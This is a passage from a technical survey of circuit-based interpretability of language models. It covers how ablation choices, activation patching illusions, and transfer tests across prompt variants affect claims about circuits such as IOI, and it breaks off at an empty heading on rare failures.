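Two other published circuits were just as sensitive to the replacement values. One completes Python documentation strings in a four-layer model without MLPs, and its edge-level score was much higher with averages than with activations from another prompt. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in the language model Pythia 2.8B. When Miller and colleagues replaced the whole model's activations with averages, it picked the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they used activations from a prompt about another athlete, who always played a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%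 because the replacement both removed the right answer and supplied a wrong one. The circuit also scored 0%, but this doesn't refute its discoverers, who wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim a complete circuit.

### A compiled network with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit of a trained network, so when two tests give different results, it is hard to tell which one is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One compiled network, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

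The network needs only two components. An MLP in the first layer marks every "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages these marks up to the current position. The head also has a direct edge from the input, but it uses that edge only for the position of each character, which it needs to average over the right characters.

Under zero ablation, this direct edge belongs to the circuit, because setting it to zero deletes the positions and the head can no longer compute a running share. Resample ablation excludes the edge. If the replacement input is z, w, w, y, x, for example, the letters are different but the third character is still in third place, so the edge delivers the same positions as before and the output does not change. Mean ablation also excludes the edge, provided that the researcher averages each position separately.

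Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this network to grade three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. They counted the direct edge as part of the true circuit. But the algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to ablate edges and graded all three against the circuit without the direct edge. All three recovered that circuit perfectly.

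*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the same difference in ordinary language models, where zero ablation required more components than mean ablation to maintain good performance.

### A flaw in the score or an unanswered question

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For IOI, they suggest zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to those who only want to know how the model picks the right name.

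This is clearly correct for X-Proportion, where both circuits are exact. One contains everything the head needs to work, and the other contains only what makes it respond to the letters. No further measurement could show which is the true circuit, so the researcher has to decide first whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

But the argument does not apply to most of the changes that moved the IOI score. Nobody has a reason to explain IOI relative to an average over exactly seven prompts per template. If the score keeps rising as the average covers more prompts, the estimate has not settled and needs more prompts. Averaging before dividing and averaging after dividing give different summaries of the same runs, so the researcher should say which one the claim is about. Miller and colleagues themselves correctly say that a circuit defined as a set of edges should be tested by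 ablating edges rather than nodes. By that standard the IOI circuit overshoots, and redefining the task doesn't help. The gap between ABBA and BABA prompts shows that the circuit reproduces the model's preference more fully for one name order than for the other.

The replacement values can be zeros, or they can come from ABC prompts or from prompts with the names exchanged. Each choice is suited to a different question about the network, and a score has no definite meaning until the researcher has picked a question.

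### Replacement values that the network never produces

A test may not answer the question it was designed for, because a replacement can put the network into a state that no input would produce. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* raises this objection to zero and mean ablation. For example, if a component's activations form a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle, where training has not shaped the network's behaviour.

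The effect measured by mean ablation can be partly luck. Suppose that setting a component to its average activation raises a network's estimate of some quantity by one unit, even though the component is irrelevant to the inputs being tested. If the estimate was one unit too high, mean ablation doubles the error and the component looks useful, but if the estimate was one unit too low, mean ablation removes the error and the component looks harmful. Chan and colleagues prefer to use activations from randomly chosen inputs, which are at least values the component produces.

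Li and Janson (2024) address the opposite danger in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. An activation from another input carries information about that input, as in the sports example, and later components act on that information. They call the resulting damage spoofing, to distinguish it from the damage caused by missing information. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. If a random activation gives a higher loss than this constant, the whole difference is spoofing, because the constant carries no more information about the actual input than the random activation does.

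Resampling and optimal ablation give different results on Chan and colleagues' hypothetical network, in which one component, M3, takes over when another, M2, outputs zero. Resampling shows that the network uses M2. Under optimal ablation M2 looks dispensable, because the best constant does at least as well as zero, and zero triggers the fallback to M3. Both results are correct, so someone explaining how the network currently works needs the resampling result, while someone planning to remove M2 needs the one from optimal ablation.

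Researchers who delete words from a model's input have the same problem but can measure it more easily. Hase and colleagues deleted the same random words in five ways, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they trained to classify text. On a sentiment dataset, BERT lost up to 10 percentage points more accuracy when zeros replaced the words than when a special mask token did.

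Hase and colleagues then included inputs with deleted words in training, so that such inputs were no longer unfamiliar. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods. It also lowered the scores of many explanations. One common score measures how far a model's confidence drops when researchers delete the words that an explanation marks as important. For one method of finding explanations, this score fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made the scores of the ordinary models easier to raise. But their remedy changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

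Models also differ in which replacements are unfamiliar to them. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) altered sentences from film reviews and measured what share of the results were less probable under the model than 99% of the original sentences. In one comparison, they replaced the words marked as important with an "unknown word" token. The share was 0.6% for a version of the language model Gemma-2b that they had fine-tuned on the task and 97.5% for the off-the-shelf instruction-tuned version. When another language model filled the gaps with fluent text, the share for the instruction-tuned version was 1.4% to 8.3%, depending on which model wrote the text. However, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had trained those models to write text that changes the answer, so the fluent replacements carried information of their own.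 The "unknown word" token carried little information but was unfamiliar to the instruction-tuned version. Ablation inside a network involves the same trade-off between familiarity and added information.

### Patches that work through unused pathways

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction, meaning a combination of the numbers in an activation, that carries a concept. It adjusts the direction until patching it alone changes the output as a high-level algorithm predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction can pass this test even though the network never uses it.

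The example network has three hidden neurons and outputs its own input. The first neuron copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second connects to the output with a weight of 2 but is zero on every input. The third copies the input and connects to the output with a weight of 1, so it alone produces the output. For the inputs 1 and 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

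The researcher now patches the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally, from the second run into the first. The first neuron differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of the two neurons. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third neuron. To detect the illusion, Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output, which here is the first neuron, and patching again. This leaves only the second neuron, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

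In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues had seen in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, also trace much of the trouble to training. They prove that if one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts separately approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-neuron network, patching everything raises the output by 4, and so does patching the mixed direction alone. The remainder adds 4 to the third neuron and subtracts 2 from the second, whose weight is 2, so the two changes cancel in the output.

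Patching one direction can change the output more than patching the whole activation, if the rest of the activation pushes the output the other way. Suppose the two activations differ by Δ = (4, 0, 4) and the weights to the output are w = (0, 2, 1). Patching a direction d of length 1 changes the output by (d · Δ)(w · d). This is at most (w · Δ + |w||Δ|) / 2, or about 8.3, which is more than twice the change of 4 from replacing all three neurons. A training objective that always rewards a larger effect would select the direction that reaches this maximum.

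Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in fourteen language models. Just before the output, DAS with its usual objective had a much larger effect than patching the whole state. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effect was three times as large. When they trained DAS to match the whole-state effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. This fits Wu and colleagues' diagnosis, but it also means that a large effect from a learned direction is weak evidence about the network.

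Natural activations can also combine into an unnatural one without any training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of (r, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. With enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. Resample ablation of a circuit and causal scrubbing face the same problem on a larger scale, because they mix real activations from different prompts.

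Grant and colleagues also measured such shifts in three common methods, including DAS. Many shifts are harmless because they don't affect anything that later layers compute. Others are misleading. In one of their examples, a network has three hidden units, and inputs of class A activate the first or the second. The researcher adds the average difference between classes A and B to two inputs of class B, and the network answers "A" both times. One answer comes through the first unit, as it can for real inputs of class A, but the other comes only through the third unit, which no real input activates. The answers alone do not reveal this difference. An additional training penalty kept patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy, but Grant and colleagues caution that even with smaller shifts, the patched network may still rely on a pathway that real inputs don't use.

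One safeguard is to check how far a patched activation lies from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags patches by this distance and treats flagged patches as suspect if they also have a sizeable effect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether the distance is informative. They took four language models, from GPT-2 small to models with about 7 billion parameters, and added pathways that are inactive on every test prompt but can activate when a patch pushes the network into an unusual state. They could then switch these pathways off to see which patches had depended on them.

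Liu and Chen looked only at patches that had produced the expected answer. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the patches that had worked through a planted pathway, because these patches tended to lie closer to natural activations than the legitimate ones did. A version of the measure in *reward-lens* did better than chance in some models and worse in others. A check on later layers worked better. It kept each later neuron within the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This identified planted pathways well when they pushed single neurons outside their usual ranges, but much less reliably when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

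In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a subject-verb agreement task, but only with a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had deliberately prevented from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. The danger therefore looks minor for ordinary patches in small models, although the check can miss pathways whose neurons all stay within their usual ranges. Those ranges come from the prompts of one task, so a neuron that is inactive on all of those prompts may be active on other text. A patch that activates it is misleading about this task, but the pathway may still matter on other text.

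### What benchmarks fix by convention

In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues pair every test item with fixed counterfactual inputs. The replacement values for scoring a circuit come from these inputs, whatever method found the circuit. For multiple-choice questions, for example, the counterfactual has different answer letters or a different order of options. They cite the argument that components then take only values they would actually produce. Grant and colleagues prove that this holds for each component but not for the combination of values.

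The convention makes methods comparable, but it favours those that search for circuits with the same kind of replacement. Mueller and colleagues ran one search method, edge attribution patching, with three kinds of replacement value and scored all the resulting circuits with counterfactual inputs. The error in the table is the distance of faithfulness from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes:

| Replacement value during the search | Error on IOI, GPT-2 small | Error on IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Agreement with a known circuit (higher is better) |
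|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual input | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| No search (random circuits) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

On GPT-2 small, searching with counterfactual inputs reduces the error to about a tenth. Mueller and colleagues expected an advantage, partly because the search then resembles the test. The last column is for a network they trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could check the edges directly. On that network, counterfactual inputs did slightly worse than the other two. One small network is not much evidence, and the X-Proportion example suggests that even a known circuit can depend on the kind of ablation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the large lead on GPT-2 small as proof of better circuits.

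Other researchers have taken up the convention. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a community competition that used the benchmark and scored methods by their faithfulness across circuit sizes.

Even when each item has a fixed counterfactual, that counterfactual may not match the question that someone relying on the explanation wants answered. If an item and its counterfactual are both multiple-choice questions with four options, a circuit can score well without the parts that recognise the format. Scoring the same circuits with a second set of counterfactuals would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the choice of counterfactuals. In the benchmark's second track, on where a network stores a given variable, Mueller and colleagues drop every item for which the model gets the original or any of its counterfactuals wrong. Explanations in that track are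 therefore never tested on the model's mistakes, although Mueller and colleagues mention this as a possible extension.

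## Experiments that test a circuit on other inputs of the same task

Researchers can also keep the ablation method the same and change the prompts. They take a circuit found on one set of prompts and score it on another set that poses the same task in a different form. If the score does not drop, the circuit explains the model's behavior on more than the original prompts. A drop is harder to interpret, because either the model works differently on the new prompts or the circuit was already incomplete.

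### The IOI circuit when both names repeat

Wang and colleagues confused GPT-2 small by adding a sentence that mentions Mary again, so that both names appear twice. Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the original IOI circuit on prompts like these and on other variants, and found that it did significantly better than the full model.

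In the full model, one of the S-Inhibition Heads splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". When only the circuit runs, the same head attends mostly to the second "John". The circuit's repeat-detecting heads are active mainly at that position, which holds the wrong answer in every variant, so the circuit reliably suppresses that answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject. It does not happen on ordinary IOI prompts, where only the subject's name repeats.

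Most of the circuit's heads kept the attention patterns they have on ordinary prompts, and the circuit kept finding the right name. But the full model makes many errors on such prompts, and the circuit does not reproduce them, so checking only the attention patterns and the circuit's answers would wrongly suggest that the explanation generalises. If the circuit kept its logit difference of 3.10 on the prompts where Wang and colleagues measured 1.23 for the full model, its faithfulness would be about 2.5, with a floor of zero. A transfer test therefore has to compare the circuit with the full model, errors included, rather than with the right answer.

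### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer on a larger scale, using IOI, addition, the completion of a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists items and the boxes that hold them ("The key is in box D, the rose is in box C") and then asks what one of the boxes contains. They wrote 32 variants of these tasks and compared only pairs that differ in one respect. Some variants add a third name or more boxes. Others change the wording or word order, replace names with labels such as "Person X", or place the queried item anywhere from first to eighth in the list.

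Rai and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out combinations in which the model could not do the task. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to estimate each edge's importance and kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit. They then scored the circuit on 200 held-out prompts from its own variant and on the test prompts of the other variants. The replacement values came from altered versions of the prompts being scored, so testing a circuit on another variant also changed the distribution those values came from.

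A circuit from variant i fails on variant j if it scores lower there than j's own circuit does, by more than sampling noise:

f(circuit from j, prompts from j) − f(circuit from i, prompts from j) > noise floor

Here f is the normalised faithfulness score. To set the noise floor, Rai and colleagues resampled a variant's test prompts twice, recorded the difference between the two scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor is the value that 95% of these differences fall below. For each pair of variants, they used the larger of the two floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

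| Task | Both directions transfer | Only one direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. The totals mostly describe entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs.

The largest drop that Rai and colleagues highlight is for entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On questions about the eighth item, the circuit found on eighth-item questions scores 0.93, while the circuit found on first-item questions scores only 0.27. (The paper's main text also gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on its own questions, but the full results give 0.80.) The eighth-item circuit scores 1.22 on first-item questions, which counts as a successful transfer because only a shortfall counts as a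 failure. The IOI circuit would pass such a test on the prompts where it outperforms GPT-2 small.

Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer is one-way, one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may be distinct but overlap. Their full results also point to a third explanation, that the search sometimes produces a poor circuit. On entity-binding prompts with three items, Qwen's three-item circuit scores only 0.41, while its circuits from the other list lengths score between 0.82 and 1.55 and all pass. The three-item circuit falls short on every other length by 0.26 to 0.62, so all six pairs count as one-way transfers. A poor three-item circuit could easily produce this pattern even if the model handled every list length in the same way. The noise floor does not rule this out, because Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts but kept the circuit fixed.

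They treat only the seven pairs that fail in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms. Some of these failures are narrow. In Qwen, for example, the eighth-item circuit fails on fourth-item questions with a score of 0.92 against 0.98. The most convincing case is the change from names to labels such as "Person X" in IOI, which fails in both directions in all three models, with shortfalls of 8 to 27 points. This changes more than the vocabulary, because the word "Person" now appears before both candidates and again just before the answer, so the model has to pick a letter instead of a name.

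### One circuit for two tasks

Another experiment by Rai and colleagues shows why a good score on a varied dataset does not settle the matter. They ran the circuit search on a half-and-half mixture of two tasks and scored the result on each task separately. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
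|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits don't work on each other's tasks, but the mixed circuit does as well on each task as the circuit dedicated to it. The mixed circuit is largely a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% occur in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

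The search produces such bundles because it averages each edge's estimated importance over all the prompts. An edge that matters only for addition keeps half of its importance if half of the prompts are additions, which can still place it in the top 5%. The tasks do not need to be equally common. When GPT-2 small was given a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts, the resulting circuit did as well on IOI as the circuit found on IOI alone once IOI made up 40% of the prompts. The circuit found on sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on IOI.

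Rai and colleagues tried their main search method on ten combinations of model and task pair, and the mixed circuit covered both tasks in all ten. With a cruder method, it did so in seven of nine. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding. So a search can merge two mechanisms without this showing in the faithfulness score, but it does not always do so.

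If a circuit still scores high after a researcher adds more kinds of prompt to the dataset, it contains what the model needs for those prompts. The score doesn't show whether the model uses one general mechanism for all of them or a separate one for each kind. This matters for claims about new inputs, because a general mechanism would probably handle a new kind of prompt too, whereas a collection of separate ones covers only the kinds in the dataset.

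Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by which edges matter on each one, then searching for one circuit per group. For all seven pairs that failed in both directions, the grouping largely separated the two variants. The circuits for those groups split clearly between the variants in four cases, compared with two when the groups were random. For the remaining pairs, grouping was not consistently better than random division. They present the groups as hypotheses to test, and these results don't support a much stronger claim.

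### Comparing circuits by their edges

Many studies compare circuits for different variants of a task without running one variant's circuit on another. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measures the importance of each edge in the network by the average rise in loss from ablating that edge alone. One can then compare two kinds of input by the rank correlation between their edge importances, which is 1 if both kinds rank the edges in the same order.

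Sun applied this to addition in gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters. Each operand had one to eight digits, which gives 64 kinds of sum. If a correlation of at least 0.6 counts as the same circuit, the 64 kinds fall into about five groups, such as sums of equally long numbers and sums in which the first number is longer. At a cut-off of 0.4 they form a single group, and as the cut-off approaches 1 each kind becomes its own group. Because the number of groups depends on the cut-off, the analysis can't establish how many mechanisms the model has.

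The groups correspond to differences in the model's behaviour. Gemma-2-2b is more accurate when the longer number comes first, and for some pairs of lengths, swapping the operands changes accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun found a similar link in phi-1.5 on logical expressions containing only "not", "True" and "False". Parentheses cannot change the value of such an expression, but they changed which edges mattered and lowered the model's accuracy by 40%.

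Sun defines a model's stability on a task as the average similarity between two randomly drawn kinds of input, taking the lowest average over several ways of dividing up the task. Sun weights each kind by how often it occurs, deliberately treating differences on rare kinds as unimportant. Suppose 99% of inputs share one ranking of edges and the other 1% share an unrelated one. The average similarity between two random draws is then 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98, so the model looks almost perfectly stable even though an attacker could send only inputs from the 1%.

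In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues (2026) went further and extracted a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Makou, Niu and colleagues, the prompts fall into families with similar circuits, and different templates lead to systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues, like Sun, did not test whether one family's circuit works on another family's prompts.

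### Different edges that do the same work

Makou and colleagues show that comparing edges without such a test can mislead. They chose a task whose rule stays the same while the words change. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. All the words in a prompt are about equally common in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models.

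Makou and colleagues drew words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control set that drew words in proportion to their frequency. For each of the five conditions and each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), they searched for a circuit three times with fresh prompts, which gave 75 circuits. The search goes through the edges and drops each one whose value can be replaced with little change to the output. The replacement values came from prompts in which random words from the same band took the place of the five repeated words.

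Most of the variation between circuits came from the search, although the circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words contained more edges, and in Pythia-1.4b, circuits for different bands shared only 37% of the edges that occurred in either. But two searches on the same band of Pythia-1.4b produced circuits that shared only 39%.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences mattered by taking the edges that all five conditions shared and adding the edges found only for one band. If the added edges were specific to that band's computation, they should have helped little on the other bands. In Pythia-1.4b they raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own band and by 0.73 on the others, whereas the same number of random edges raised it by 0.01. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself.

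They also tested a shared core, the edges that occurred in at least three of the five conditions. In the models above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The result depends heavily on how the core is defined, since the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 67% in the same models. This core leaves out any edge that only one or two conditions selected, unlike the mixed circuits of Rai and colleagues, which include everything that some prompts need. The majority core should therefore have done badly on any band with a mechanism of its own.

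Makou and colleagues also ran a test that did not involve circuits. They took the residual stream at the final position of one prompt and pasted it into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, at the layer where this worked best, the output switched to the first prompt's target in at least 94% of cases. The rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

Each set of edges kept a small advantage, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points, on the band where it had been found. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation, and Makou and colleagues attribute it to the replacement values. Its disappearance is weak evidence for the larger models, whose circuits hardly work under zero ablation, but the advantage is small in any case. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, edges found for one band again helped nearly as much on the other bands, although the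 circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger.

### Could the method have found a difference?

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected one if it existed. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task in which a cue at the start of each prompt set which of two rules applied. One rule was to copy the word that had followed the query earlier in the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and give an answer memorised in training.

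Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, Makou and colleagues checked with direct ablations that the rules relied on different parts of the model. In six models, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLPs in those layers had the opposite effect.

The same search and transfer tests then gave a clear result in all six. Circuits from repeated searches for one rule worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for one rule reached only 58% accuracy on the other, and the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. So the method can detect mechanisms that are as cleanly separated as these. The control does not test whether it can detect mechanisms that are less cleanly separated, as they might be in a large pretrained model.

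All of these tests cut individual edges. Node tests, which many studies use, are more lenient because they also keep edges that the circuit omits. Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions in both ways. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher under the node test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4b, where a set of edges that does little on its own looked nearly complete. A node test of transfer could similarly hide a failure, because the extra edges might do what the circuit does not.

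### Shared parts that do different work

Two circuits that overlap may still work by different mechanisms. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues found that one IOI head can carry entirely different signals on different templates while keeping the same general role. For instance, a Name Mover Head copies a name on both templates but responds to different information on each.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues reported a related problem for single neurons in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Researchers often collect the sentences that activate a neuron most and look for a common theme to find out what the neuron detects. For neurons in BERT, the apparent theme changed with the dataset the sentences came from. If a dataset consists of questions, for example, the sentences that activate a neuron most can only be questions, whatever else activates it. The problem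 also affects feature dictionaries that researchers build from web text and then use on chat.

### How both results can be right

Rai and colleagues conclude that models use several mechanisms within one task, and Makou and colleagues that circuits with different edges can implement the same one. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Rai and colleagues | Makou and colleagues |
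|---|---|---|
| What changes between sets of prompts | Wording, order, position, number and kind of items | How common the words are |
| Models | GPT-2 small and models with 7 and 8 billion parameters | Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion |
| Searches per set | One | Three |
| Main measure | Logit difference relative to the full model | Share of prompts with the right top answer |
| Evidence of a different mechanism | A shortfall larger than sampling noise, in both directions | Edges that help mainly on their own set |

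The first row probably matters most. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying procedure unchanged, whereas moving the queried item down a list changes the position the model has to retrieve it from, and Rai and colleagues cite earlier work that found three interacting mechanisms in entity binding. The studies also agree where they overlap. Sequence completion, which is close to the copying task of Makou and colleagues, is the only task on which every pair Rai and colleagues tested transferred in both directions. Model size is a less likely explanation, since those pairs transferred in GPT-2 small and in both larger models, and transfer from names to "Person X" failed in all three.

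The results also depend on how each study judged transfer. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rare words reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached only 72% on rare ones. Rai and colleagues would probably have counted many of these pairs as one-way transfers. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits and point out that it reversed in four of the five models on subject-verb agreement. Some of the 86 one-way transfers may have a similarly mundane cause. The overlap between circuits is consistent with this. Circuits in one-way pairs share a median of 55% of their edges, close to the 54% for pairs that transfer in both directions and the 58% for circuits found on separate halves of one variant's prompts. The median is 45% for the seven pairs that fail in both directions.

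Accuracy can also miss differences that the logit difference shows. If a circuit halves the model's preference for the right word but still ranks it first, its accuracy is unchanged, but its logit-difference score is about 0.5. Both studies cut individual edges, so the lenient kind of test does not explain their disagreement.

The evidence so far supports the view that a network uses different mechanisms within a task when the input changes in a few specific ways, especially when names are replaced with "Person X". It does not show that the mechanism changed in each of the 93 pairs where transfer failed.

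### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A more direct comparison would make both kinds of change in one model. Researchers could give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct entity-binding prompts with eight items and separately vary how common the item words are and which item the question asks about. They would run several searches for each combination, cut individual edges, and measure the KL divergence between the circuit and the full model on every prompt, so that overshoots count as errors.

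If transfer depends on the kind of change, circuits should transfer between common and rare words but not between the first and the eighth item. If the drop between positions is no larger than the drop between repeated searches at one position, it comes from the search. Testing larger circuits would not be enough to tell these explanations apart, because any circuit transfers once it is big enough to contain both mechanisms.

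Direct ablation would be stronger evidence. As in the two-rule control, researchers would look for parts whose removal ruins answers about the first item but not the eighth, and for other parts with the opposite effect. Finding both kinds would be good evidence of separate mechanisms, whatever the circuit search returned, but finding neither would be weaker evidence against them, because backup heads like those in the IOI circuit can take over from a disabled part. The result would also apply only to the variants the researchers thought of, which is one reason to search for failing inputs automatically or to certify a circuit over a whole set of inputs.

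## Searching for inputs where an explanation fails, and proving there are none

One way to search for failing inputs is to draw a very large number of prompts, score the circuit on each one and look at the worst results, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). They tested three published circuits: the IOI circuit, the circuit for completing Python documentation strings, and the circuit for a "greater-than" task. In that task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a two-digit number above 32.

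### The worst of a million pairs

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 prompts to score and 1,000 prompts to supply replacement values. They ran the circuit on all one million pairs and measured the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's on each pair. This divergence is never negative, so gains on some prompts cannot cancel out losses on others, as they can in causal scrubbing. If the full model is almost certain of one token, the divergence is roughly minus the natural logarithm of the probability the circuit gives that token. A divergence of 0.6 means the circuit gives it about 55%, and a divergence of 5 means less than 1%.

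The original datasets paired each prompt with a very similar replacement prompt. For IOI the two had the same place and object, for the documentation strings they differed only in the parameter names, and for greater-than they had the same event and century. The main test dropped these restrictions, and a second test restored them:

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
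|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mixed freely | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched as in the original data | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Documentation strings | Mixed freely | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Documentation strings | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Mixed freely | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Mixing multiplies the mean divergence by about 9 for IOI and by about 26 for greater-than. Three quarters of the mixed IOI pairs have a divergence above 4, so the circuit fails this test on most of them.

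uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixing on the ground that, in Wang and colleagues' account, the model finds the right name without using the place or the object, so changing them should do no harm. That makes it a fair test of the claim that nothing outside the circuit matters. It is less fair to a circuit that is only meant to explain the choice between two names. In the worst pair, the full model completes "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", while the circuit's first choice is "them". In the replacement prompt, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone, and "them" would be a natural way to continue. The circuit seems to be partly completing the replacement prompt, which is the kind of damage that Li and Janson call spoofing.

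The matched pairs are better evidence against the IOI circuit. The circuit is usually close to the full model on them, but its error on the worst pair is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In one of the ten worst pairs listed, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model outputs "Stephen", but the circuit outputs "Jacob" with high confidence. This is an ordinary prompt from the task's templates. In three of the ten pairs, the replacement prompt also happened to contain the subject's name, which may have added to the error.

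Six of the ten worst mixed pairs in IOI mention a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace, though the dataset has eight objects in all. But a single prompt about Erica, Justin and a kiss accounts for four of the six, and the other four pairs involve a basketball. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, those with kisses and necklaces did especially badly at the extreme percentiles, but so did those with some other objects and combinations of object and place. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They did not test this, and with so few objects it is hard to tell whether romance or some other peculiarity of the two words is responsible.

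For the documentation strings, seven of the ten worst mixed pairs used the same replacement prompt. That prompt has a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even where the scored prompt did not contain it. The greater-than circuit did best, and its top prediction matched the full model's even in its ten worst mixed pairs. A researcher could have predicted its failure on those pairs, since most combined a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a replacement year ending in 01, which allows nearly every answer.

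### What a sample says about rare failures

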